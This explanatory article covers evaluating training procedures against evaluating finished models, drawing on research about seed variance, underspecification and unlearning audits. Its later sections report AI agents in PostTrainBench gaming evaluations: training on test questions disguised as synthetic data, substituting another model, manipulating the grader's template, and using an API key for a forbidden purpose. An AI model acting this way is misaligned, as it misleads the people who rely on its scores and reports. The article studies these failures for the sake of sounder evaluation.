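# Evaluating Training Procedures Instead of Finished Models

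## The difference between a training procedure and the model it produces

A training procedure is a program that takes inputs, usually data and an existing model, and returns a new or altered model. To find out whether a procedure works, one can test a model it has already produced, or run it again, preferably on inputs its inventor has never seen, and test the result. The submitter is the human or AI agent whose procedure is being evaluated, and the evaluator is the party that judges it.

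Testing a finished model costs less than testing the procedure that trained it, and it is the right test for a buyer who will use only that model. It is less suited to drawing conclusions about the procedure. A laboratory that adopts a technique for making models less deceptive will apply it to future models, and a good score for one past model is only indirect evidence about those.

### Training, seeds and test data

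A modern AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes on a set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a specific dataset, such as radiological images.

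For someone who writes a fine-tuning method, the base model is whatever model the method starts from, however much training that model has already had. A procedure that changes a trained model, for example to remove a fault or a piece of knowledge, is called an intervention.

Every training run is partly random. The program draws random starting weights and shuffles the training examples, and a number called the seed determines the results of both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce models with different weights, and sometimes noticeably different behaviour. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested the two sources of randomness separately on small language models of 300 million weights, training five models per condition and measuring each model's loss, or how badly it predicts text. The standard deviation of the loss across runs was 0.0082 when both the starting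 weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either source alone produced nearly the whole spread, so an evaluator gains little by fixing just one of them.

Held-out test data are questions that the evaluator keeps from the submitter and uses to score a model. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on them. However, these questions test the model, not the procedure that produced it. To test the procedure on something new, the evaluator must run it on a held-out input, which is a dataset, base model or task that the submitter did not see while developing the procedure.

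### Two scores

Write P for the procedure, x for its input (the base model, data and task together) and s for the seed. One run returns one finished model, or artifact, P(x, s). Let S be the scoring rule, for instance the percentage of held-out test questions that a model answers correctly. The artifact score is then

S(P(x₀, s₀)),

where x₀ and s₀ are the particular input and seed behind the model that the submitter hands in. The procedure score is

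the average of S(P(x, s)) over inputs x and seeds s.

An evaluator with n inputs and m seeds per input trains n × m models and averages their scores.

Suppose two methods, X and Y, compete on the same input, and each author trains three models and submits the best.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Score of the submitted model | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 71 | 58 | 62 | 71 | 63.7 |
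| Y | 66 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 66.0 |

Grading the artifact puts X first, by four points. Grading the procedure puts Y first, by 2.3. Both rankings are correct answers, to different questions. A user who wants one model and will never train another should take the 71, provided that it holds up on fresh test questions. A user who will run the method again should expect about 64 from X and 66 from Y. (Picking the best seed is also a simple way to game a contest, and three seeds are few for a gap this small.)

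Using the average is a convention, and sometimes a poor one. If S measures how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer may care more about the worst run than the typical one, and Y leads 65 to 58 on the worst run. The evaluator can replace the average with the minimum, or with the share of runs above some threshold, without changing anything else in the scheme. An artifact score is a single number, so it can't be summarized in any of these ways.

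The table varies only the seed. Averaging over inputs is harder because someone must first decide which inputs count. For example, a method that does nothing for large models has failed if it was advertised as general, but not if it was meant for small models. The procedure has no definite score until the evaluator and the submitter agree on a range for the input x.

### Classifiers and learning algorithms

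The distinction is older than large language models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separated a classifier, a function that assigns an example to a category, from the learning algorithm that builds classifiers from labelled examples. He illustrated the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and ships it in the device, so it wants the most accurate classifier it can find. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter ships the learning algorithm instead, because the filter learns from the messages each user flags. Each mailbox is a new x in the notation above, and the company never sees most of the resulting classifiers.

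Dietterich divided the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types, according to whether the researcher studies one application domain or several, evaluates classifiers or algorithms, estimates accuracy or chooses between alternatives, and has a lot of data or a little. The ninth question, which held-out inputs address, is which of two algorithms will do better in new domains. He called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning" and left it to future research.

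Dietterich also listed what can mislead a comparison. The test examples may happen to favour one side, or some may be wrongly labelled, and an evaluator can allow for both by considering the size of the test set. Luck in the choice of training data and in the random starting weights can also mislead, and he argued that the evaluator has to run the learning algorithm several times to measure it. He formally defined the comparison as one of procedure scores, in which two algorithms count as equal if they have the same chance of error when the training set and the test example are both drawn at random.

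Evaluating a training procedure requires running it repeatedly, and even in 1998 some algorithms took too much computation for that. For algorithms that can be run only once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers by counting the examples that only one of them gets right. In his experiments, the test rarely reported a difference where none existed. But it does not measure variation from the training set or from randomness inside the algorithm, so he advised using it only when the researcher believes both are small.

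Two neural networks often perform differently even when the same training procedure produced them. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding the names in a text, they trained 100,000 networks with the same code and settings but different random numbers, then split them into two groups as if they came from different methods. They compared models across the groups with a significance test that should find a difference in at most 5% of cases when none exists. It found one in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task.

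The problem remains even when contestants train many models and submit the one that does best on a separate development set. Reimers and Gurevych took the best of 50 models from each side, and the test still found a "significant" difference in 9% to 29% of cases. The test correctly showed that one model was better than another on that kind of data, but it was a mistake to treat this as a result about the method.

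### One checkpoint and twenty-five

The terms "artifact" and "procedure" in this sense come from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021). Thousands of papers had studied Google's language model BERT, mostly through a few public checkpoints (saved sets of weights). A finding about one of these checkpoints might reflect BERT's design and training data, or it might be an accident of one run. To tell which, Sellam and colleagues repeated the pre-training 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips. They averaged the scores over seeds, which gives the procedure score for a single fixed input.

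In a case study of gender bias, researchers used BERT to build systems that decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between the systems' decisions and the real share of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy varied little across pre-training seeds, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one checkpoint could therefore have concluded that BERT had almost none of this bias or that it had a lot.

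Sellam and colleagues then tested an intervention, further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The treated models had correlations between 0.0 and 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range, so if they had compared one treated model with one unrelated untreated model, either could have had the higher correlation. Instead, they compared each treated model with the untreated model it came from. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a drop that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.001). They needed many starting models to reach this conclusion about the intervention.

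### How much the seed matters now

BERT is small and old, and not every score varies this much. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pre-training runs of language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, with a few outlier runs. At three billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds. The method it studies, a warm-up on artificial data, added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one run would have been enough to measure its effect on the average score. On a test of grammar, though, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could not show whether the warm-up helped or hurt.

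Broad averages seem to hold steady across random seeds while narrower measures vary, and fine-tuning often adds more variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy over five seeds on several standard language tasks. No seed did best throughout, so an evaluator cannot solve the problem by choosing a good one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project that had ranked training recipes by single runs later repeated one recipe with different seeds. The variance between runs was about twice what the usual error bar would cover, which reflects only the finite number of test questions.

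Safety measurements are among those that vary between runs of the same training procedure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, five times each with different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the resulting models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. They also tested the same model five times and found that its score varied too, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Repeated testing averages out this second kind of variation, but it cannot show how a model from another training run would have scored.

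Emergent misalignment is a starker case: a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with the same recipe, using two seeds for each. Two models became significantly misaligned on both seeds, and three on only one. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the harm attributable to the insecure code was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. Part of this split comes from the significance threshold, since both estimates were positive. Still, an evaluator who received only the first model would have had no firm grounds for calling the recipe dangerous.

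### What a submitter can hand over

The scores an evaluator can compute depend on what the submitter delivers. The four main possibilities are listed here from least to most evaluator control.

| Submission | Who runs the training | What the evaluator can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Submitter | Nothing, once the test questions are out |
| Model | Submitter | Test questions |
| Dataset | Evaluator | Test questions, seed, base model, training code |
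| Program | Evaluator | Test questions, seed, base model, data, task |

When a contest collects predictions, the submitter receives the test questions without the answers and returns a file of guesses, so the evaluator never sees a model. In *Codabench*, a description of a public platform for such contests, Xu, Escalera and colleagues (2021) note that organisers choose this form when they want participants to use their own computers.

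An evaluator who receives a model can at least run new tests on it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to measure how well AI agents can do post-training. Each agent got a base model and ten hours on one chip, then submitted a trained checkpoint to be scored on held-out test data. The evaluator doesn't know how a submitted checkpoint was produced, however, without inspecting the records.

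Dataset submission reverses the usual contest, with the evaluator fixing the model design and doing the training while participants compete to supply better data. In an early contest that *DataPerf* (2022) describes, participants raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% through methods such as removing wrong labels and adding unusual examples. The evaluator can repeat the training with as many seeds as the budget allows. But the dataset is still a finished product, so the contest doesn't test the method the submitter used to clean it.

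The evaluator has the whole of P only when it is submitted as a program. On Codabench, the program typically has two parts, a "fit" function that learns from labelled data and a "predict" function that makes predictions for new data, and the platform calls both. RAMP, another contest platform, trains each submission several times on different portions of the data. In its documentation's example, which predicts who survived the *Titanic*, eight models trained with the same code have accuracies between 0.82 and 0.85 on a common test set. The AlgoPerf competition, the subject of *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), also varies the task. Participants submit training algorithms, and the organisers time how fast each one brings a range of neural networks to a target score. The organisers also run each algorithm on held-out variants of those tasks. An algorithm earns no points for succeeding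 on a variant, but if it is too slow there, it loses its score on the original task.

Some set-ups fall between these forms. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents wrote each safety-training method as a self-contained program. The agents also ran the training, and a separate evaluator scored the resulting weights. The leaderboard therefore ranked trained models, although the programs were kept and anyone could rerun them.

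## When the procedure has to be run and when the model is enough

To decide something about one model, such as whether a hospital may use it, an evaluator should test that model. The evaluator has to run the training procedure again if the claim is about the models that other runs would produce. A few properties, such as whether a person's data has been unlearned, are by definition properties of the procedure, so no test of a single model can establish them.

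| Claim | What to evaluate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This model is fit for this use | The model | Its users will deal with these weights and no others |
| The method will work on the next model | The procedure, on held-out inputs | The next model does not exist yet, and a past success may depend on its input |
| Method X beats method Y | Both procedures, with several seeds each | Two models can differ by luck when the methods do not |
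| A bad outcome is rare across training runs | The procedure, many times | One model shows one outcome and almost nothing about its frequency |
| The owner has removed a person's data from the model, or trained it in a way that protects privacy | The procedure, plus evidence that the owner ran it | The claim compares what the procedure returns with the data and without it |

In many announcements, developers make two of these claims at once. A developer who reports that a new method removed a fault is claiming both that the model no longer has the fault and that the method was the reason. Testing the model can settle only the first claim, because any further training might have had the same effect.

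A single model is sometimes enough to refute a claim about a procedure. For example, one treated model that still has a fault disproves the claim that the method always removes it. A good model is much weaker evidence for such a claim, because a method that fails in one run out of five still usually produces a good model. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore test the submitted model first and pay for reruns only if it passes.

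### Models that tie on the usual test

Rerunning a training procedure is worth the money only if its runs can produce models that aren't equivalent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models can look equivalent on the usual test and still behave differently in use. They call a training pipeline (their term for a procedure) underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the seed determine which of these models a run returns.

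D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of infectious disease, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days an infection lasts. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected with the first pair and 15% with the second. In their simulations, the starting guess for D determined which values of β and D the fitting program returned, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

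The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to look for the same problem in neural networks. The runs differed only in their seeds. They then tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, distorted copies of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
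|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, about one run in twenty falls outside the range from 15% to 25%. A developer could not have avoided the weak models by picking those that scored best on ordinary photographs, because these scores had no clear correlation with accuracy on distorted images. However, a change of conditions does not always widen the spread. All 50 models did badly on ObjectNet, with nearly the same accuracy.

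The larger classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested also varied between runs. It had learned from 300 million images before its training on ImageNet, and it scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs. Across 30 fine-tuning runs, the spread in its scores was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

Underspecification differs from a defect that all runs share. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Ink was a useful clue in the training photographs, so most well-trained models would probably learn to use it, and an evaluator could discover the problem by examining one of them. With underspecification, the runs score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere, and an evaluator can't discover those differences by examining only one model.

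A developer who wants to deploy a single model can deal with underspecification by testing that model under the conditions in which people will use it, without rerunning the training. But if the developer retrains with the same code, the first model's good result on pixelated images doesn't show that the new model will do well on them, even if the two have identical ordinary scores.

### Later findings on language models

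D'Amour and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers and early language models, and some later results are more reassuring. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared how models trained with different seeds predict the next piece of text at successive stages of training. The models first became more alike and then diverged, after which only the larger ones slowly converged again. Predictions of frequent words converged faster and more reliably than predictions of rare ones, so size seems to help least where a model has seen the fewest examples.

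*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for grammar, with three seeds for each training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was only 0.020, but in a tenth of cases it was 0.160 or more. The largest gaps tended to be on constructions that the models had learned less well. One run is therefore often enough to evaluate what models do reliably. Judging rare failures and half-learned behaviour from one run is riskier, and many safety questions concern these.

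Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. Two of the ten runs at the largest size in *PolyPythias* had sudden jumps in loss during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the final predictions of these two models were also unusually far from those of the others. An evaluator given one of the ten models at random would have had an 80% chance of getting one with neither problem.

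*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the models' answers more than a new pre-training seed did. If this is also true of larger models, an evaluator can observe much of the variation by repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than repeating the pre-training too. The paper also cites experiments in which runs diverged even though the researchers had fixed every seed, because the chips did not perform the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

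### The same weights from different data

In all these cases, an evaluator needs more runs because one model is too small a sample. Claims about deleted data raise another difficulty because even complete knowledge of a model's weights may not settle them.

European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a trained model may have memorised some of it. Machine unlearning removes that data's influence from the model. In exact unlearning, the owner discards the model and trains a new one without the person's data. Approximate unlearning takes less computation because the owner only adjusts the existing weights, and researchers commonly judge its success by how close the result comes to a retrained model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this criterion contradicts itself and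 that the only claims about unlearning an auditor can check are claims about the algorithm.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the program takes a small group of training examples, called a minibatch. For each example it computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error on that example fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction to the average gradient:

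new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the minibatch),

where η sets the size of the step. The examples influence the weights only through this average, and two different minibatches can have the same average.

Suppose Alice asks a company to delete her record. The company searches its training log for every minibatch that contains the record. For each one, it finds a substitute minibatch that doesn't contain the record but has the same average gradient. After the substitutions, the log describes a valid training run that never used Alice's data and ends with exactly the weights the company already has. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

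If the company can produce such a log, training with Alice's record and training without it can lead to the same weights. By the usual criterion for approximate unlearning, the company has succeeded without doing anything, because its model is identical to one it could have obtained without her. An auditor cannot tell which run took place by inspecting the weights or the intermediate checkpoints, which are the same in both logs. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the process that produced the weights. They compare it with differential privacy, which also applies to algorithms and guarantees a limit on how much any person's data can affect an output.

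They also prove that forging is possible in principle. Let σ² measure how much the updates from single examples vary around their mean. Averaging over b examples divides this variance by b, so the update from a minibatch lies ε or more from the mean with a probability of at most σ²/(bε²), by Chebyshev's inequality. Two independently drawn minibatches then produce updates within 2ε of each other with a probability of at least

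(1 − σ²/(bε²))²,

which approaches 1 as b grows. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, minibatches of 10,000 examples give a probability of at least 98%. The guarantee soon becomes impractical for closer matches, however. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the same calculation calls for 100 trillion examples per minibatch.

In their experiment, Thudi and colleagues used a search instead. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and picked training steps that had used a particular image. For each step, they drew many random minibatches without the image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the recomputed weights differed from those in the log by about 10⁻⁶. An auditor has to accept some discrepancy because the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips. The researchers considered an error this small a practical threat.

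### How hard forging is

The main reply is that a forged training step matches the real one only approximately. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check the conditions quickly, and every checkpoint that the researchers sampled met them, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two groups disagree because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error in their definition of forgery, while Baluta and colleagues allow none. Baluta and colleagues say the error matters because small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models. In a talk, Baluta presented the test as a way to resolve lawsuits over whether a company trained on an artist's work.

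But a limit of zero is too strict for many audits. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured how much honest recomputations differ in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They could eliminate the difference by using the original chip and switching off some speed optimisations. With the optimisations on, a repeated step of the digit-reading network typically differed by about 10⁻⁸, and on a different type of chip the difference reached 10⁻⁶ in some settings. An auditor who tested only one type of chip and set the limit at 10⁻⁸ could therefore reject an honest log from another type.

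When Suliman and colleagues forged a minibatch by replacing every example in it, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard numerical precision. For the digit-reading network, they found errors between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, far above the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues had reported.

Replacing one example was easier, and the error ranged from near the honest level to almost 100,000 times that level. The attack worked best on examples the model already handled well. Their gradients are small, so the attacker can swap in another example with a small gradient and barely change the average. But training passes through the dataset many times, and the attacker has to disguise the example on every pass, including the early ones when its gradient is still large.

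The auditor's margin is narrower in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that speeds up training on modern chips. Honest errors are larger in this format, and the best single-example forgeries had errors about the same size or ten times larger. The largest network in these experiments had 5.7 million weights, so it is unclear how much of the auditor's advantage would remain with today's language models.

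An attacker could also invent examples instead of searching through existing ones. For simple networks, this means solving a system of linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions, but Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find one that is also a valid training example, with pixel values in the permitted range, for instance. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove a related limit. The set of data points that match a given gradient to within ε shrinks in volume roughly as

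ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 20 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the volume is on the order of 10⁻⁶⁰. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use highly unusual data, which an auditor could detect by comparing the minibatches in the log with ordinary data.

### What remains of the argument

These replies make training logs more credible. An auditor who has a detailed log and knows how much honest recomputation varies on the owner's hardware can catch the forgeries researchers have produced so far. Thudi and colleagues argued that no log can prove unlearning, which now looks too strong in practice. They noted that their attack would not defeat every method of checking logs.

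The replies do not help an auditor who has only the final weights. Without a log, the auditor has no steps to recompute and the owner does not need a forgery. Thudi and colleagues also point out that forging is trivial when two people supplied identical records and one asks for deletion, because the owner can substitute the other's record throughout the log with no error. Tests of the model can still expose a failed deletion, for example if the model reproduces the deleted record. If it does not, the auditor may not have found a prompt that elicits it.

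Another reason to judge the algorithm, unrelated to forging, is that formal guarantees of unlearning apply to the distribution of models it produces over many runs, and a single model is only one draw from that distribution. Under these guarantees, the distribution should be almost the same as if the deleted data had never been in the training set.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such guarantees by running the procedures. The auditor sets aside some batches of data, adds a random half of them to the training set and trains a model. The auditor then applies the unlearning algorithm to remove that half, examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were in the training set. If the algorithm works, the guesses should be right about half the time. After many runs, the auditor converts the success rate into a lower bound on the leakage,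 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means the data left no trace.

The researchers tested this audit on an image collection and on text by Shakespeare. Methods with mathematical guarantees had very small bounds. For methods without guarantees, such as continuing to train on the remaining data, the bounds often exceeded 50 to 60, which is strong evidence that these methods do not remove the data's influence. A small bound is weaker evidence that a method does remove it, because a better guesser might have produced a larger bound. An auditor can't run this test on a finished model, because the auditor has to choose at random which data the model learns and then forgets.

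Running an unlearning algorithm can show whether it removes data, but not whether the company applied it to Alice's record. Thudi and colleagues treat these as separate requirements. The second requires evidence about a particular run, which might be a log or a cryptographic proof of the kind *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes.

### The case against rerunning

Reruns can be expensive. To compare two methods on four inputs with five seeds each, an evaluator has to train 40 models. This is affordable for a fine-tuning method that takes an hour on one chip, but far too expensive for pre-training a general-purpose model. Thudi and colleagues expect that even checking a training run would cost too much for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could do it for them. Money spent on reruns also can't be spent on testing the model that people will use.

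Secrecy is another obstacle. An evaluator can test a model through an interface that reveals only its answers, but running a procedure requires the code, the settings and often the training data. A company may regard all three as trade secrets, and licences or privacy law may forbid it to share the data. In a dispute over deletion, repeating the original training would even require the auditor to obtain the record that Alice wants erased. Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid this because their auditor can choose the data, but the algorithm may behave differently on the company's data than on the auditor's.

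Users need test results for the particular model they use, even if reruns are free and companies have no secrets, because a good average over runs doesn't show that every model is good. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions, changing only the random starting weights of the fine-tuning stage. Overall accuracy was similar, but accuracy on patients with one of the darker skin types varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, from 798 test cases). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but on their test data some of the ten models would have seemed fairer across skin types than others, so a clinic buying one would need the results for that model.

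The clinic's equipment can matter too. In another of their experiments, two models for detecting eye disease differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models' confidence matched their accuracy about equally well on the four camera types in the training data. On a fifth type, how well it matched differed clearly between the two models, so a clinic using one of them with that camera could not rely on their average result or on a test of the other model.

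## How submitters can game the grading of a delivered model

A clinic can rely on a test of the model it is buying only if the seller has not prepared the model for that test. A submitter can often raise a model's score without improving the model, for instance by training it on the test questions. Researchers call this gaming the evaluation or, when an AI system does it, reward hacking.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, often happens by accident because developers train on text from the internet, where the questions and answers of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are public. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) mixed five copies of some mathematics and programming test questions into the early part of a training run, and scores on those tests jumped. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*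 (2026), OpenAI announced that it was dropping a widely used programming benchmark, which it described as increasingly contaminated.

Developers can also lose track of their own data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test questions. It replaced the public test score with a score on a semi-private set of questions it had not used in training. Testing on new questions was enough here because the claim was about one finished model.

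### PostTrainBench

A submitter trying to get the highest score it can creates problems beyond accidents. In PostTrainBench (Rank et al., March 2026), the submitters are AI agents with ten hours to post-train a small base model on one H100 chip. Each agent knows the benchmark in advance, has internet access, and chooses its own data and training code.

The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the seven benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. The leading agents attempted each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark three times, or 84 runs per agent.

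The rules forbid agents to train on the test questions, change the scoring program or start from any model other than the one provided. But agents can run the scoring program during their ten hours, and they may read the questions as long as they do not train on them. Rank and colleagues call the test set held out, but only the rule against training on it keeps it out of the training data.

Another AI agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, enforces the rules. This judge reads the code from each run and decides whether the agent trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. It is instructed to treat unclear cases of overlap between the training data and the test as violations. A flagged run gets the untrained base model's score. The judge can wrongly flag a run or miss a violation, and it needs access to the code.

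In the March results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their own developers had post-trained. Rank and colleagues put the newer Claude Opus 4.7 in first place on their public leaderboard on 24 April 2026.

### What the agents did

The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. In one blatant violation, MiniMax M2.5 trained on ten copies of all 448 questions in a science benchmark and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents wrote test questions into their training scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 changed only the function names in copied programming problems.

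Other cases were more borderline. Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for the health benchmark and wrote training data to match them. Opus 4.6 generated training questions similar to the individual questions its model had failed. It also used a public dataset containing problems derived from the programming benchmark. This kind of violation is harder to detect because the questions come from a third party. Some violations may have been accidental. The tool-use benchmark is stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, apparently without identifying it as the test.

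Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and eight of them were on the programming benchmark. It also had the highest score, so Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is thin. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 attempted each combination only once, so they had a third as many chances to be flagged, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% but had no flags.

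There was also one case of model substitution, in which a submitter hands in a model that its stated training did not produce. After several failed attempts at fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's own post-trained version of the base model. The agent openly explained why in a note in its script, but the checkpoint alone would have looked like the result of successful training.

An earlier case comes from RE-Bench (2024), a set of AI research tasks by Wijk and colleagues. An agent asked to speed up a fine-tuning script instead wrote one that copied the reference model's weights and did no training.

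Some agents improved their scores by adapting to the grader. A chatbot's input must follow a template that marks who is speaking, and PostTrainBench fixes the template for each base model so that scores reflect only the training. Gemini 3 Pro trained one model on a different template, then changed the model's configuration so that the scoring program would treat it as a member of another model family and apply that template. The agent mentioned this in its final message. Rank and colleagues later repeated runs by five agents because of edits to the template.

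Even legitimate adaptation to the grader can make a score misleading. On the science benchmark, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Across all the benchmarks, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base models' average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Much of the agents' improvement over 7.5% may therefore come from learning the required format, which Rank and colleagues expect to be the easy part of the task.

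Finally, a submitter can use more resources than the rules allow. PostTrainBench gives agents a key to OpenAI's models, which they may use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. Examples written by a larger model carry over some of that model's training, so the checkpoint reflects more training than the ten-hour limit allows.

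Human help can also affect the result. Some leaderboard entries are labeled "Reprompted", which means a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. Rank and colleagues disclose this help and list the entries separately. If a submitter kept it secret, graders couldn't detect it from the weights.

### The incentive to cheat

Resetting a flagged run to the base score is a mild penalty. Let b be the base score, h the score an agent would get honestly, c the score it would get by cheating and p the chance that the judge catches it. Cheating then has an expected score of

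p × b + (1 − p) × c,

which is higher than h whenever p is less than (c − h)/(c − b).

On PostTrainBench's programming benchmark, the base models averaged 12.8% and their developers' post-trained versions averaged 71.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 40.2% without any flags. If a caught submission receives the base model's score, an agent at that level would raise its expected score by submitting the developers' versions unless the judge caught more than 53% of such cases. For an agent that could honestly reach only 20%, the judge would have to catch more than 88%. Disqualification, or a score well below the base model's, would make the incentive to cheat much weaker.

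The penalty can turn into a reward if training often makes models worse. *MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the PostTrainBench approach to models that handle images, sound and video. Six newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, had 24 hours and eight chips to improve a 30-billion-weight model on each of eight tasks. In 52.1% of the 48 combinations of agent and task, the average result was worse than the base model's.

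Liu and colleagues audited one of the three runs for each combination and flagged ten of the 48 for suspected violations. They reset these runs to the base score, as Rank and colleagues had done. Eight of the flagged runs had scored above the base, by 0.1 to 11.4 points. The other two, both by GPT-5.6-sol, had scored below it, so the reset raised their scores.

### Shortcuts in the test itself

Unlike PostTrainBench, MMPostTrainBench keeps its final questions secret. Agents get feedback from a separate set of development questions, and the final test runs in a separate computing environment. This stops an agent from training on the final questions, but the agent could still exploit a flaw in them if it can learn about the flaw elsewhere.

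Four of the ten flagged runs, including the three with the largest gains over the base, were on JointAVBench, a multiple-choice test about video with sound. The correct answer is D for 91.58% of the 1,948 questions. A model that always answered D, without using the videos as input, would score more than 20 points above the best flagged run, which scored 71.3%.

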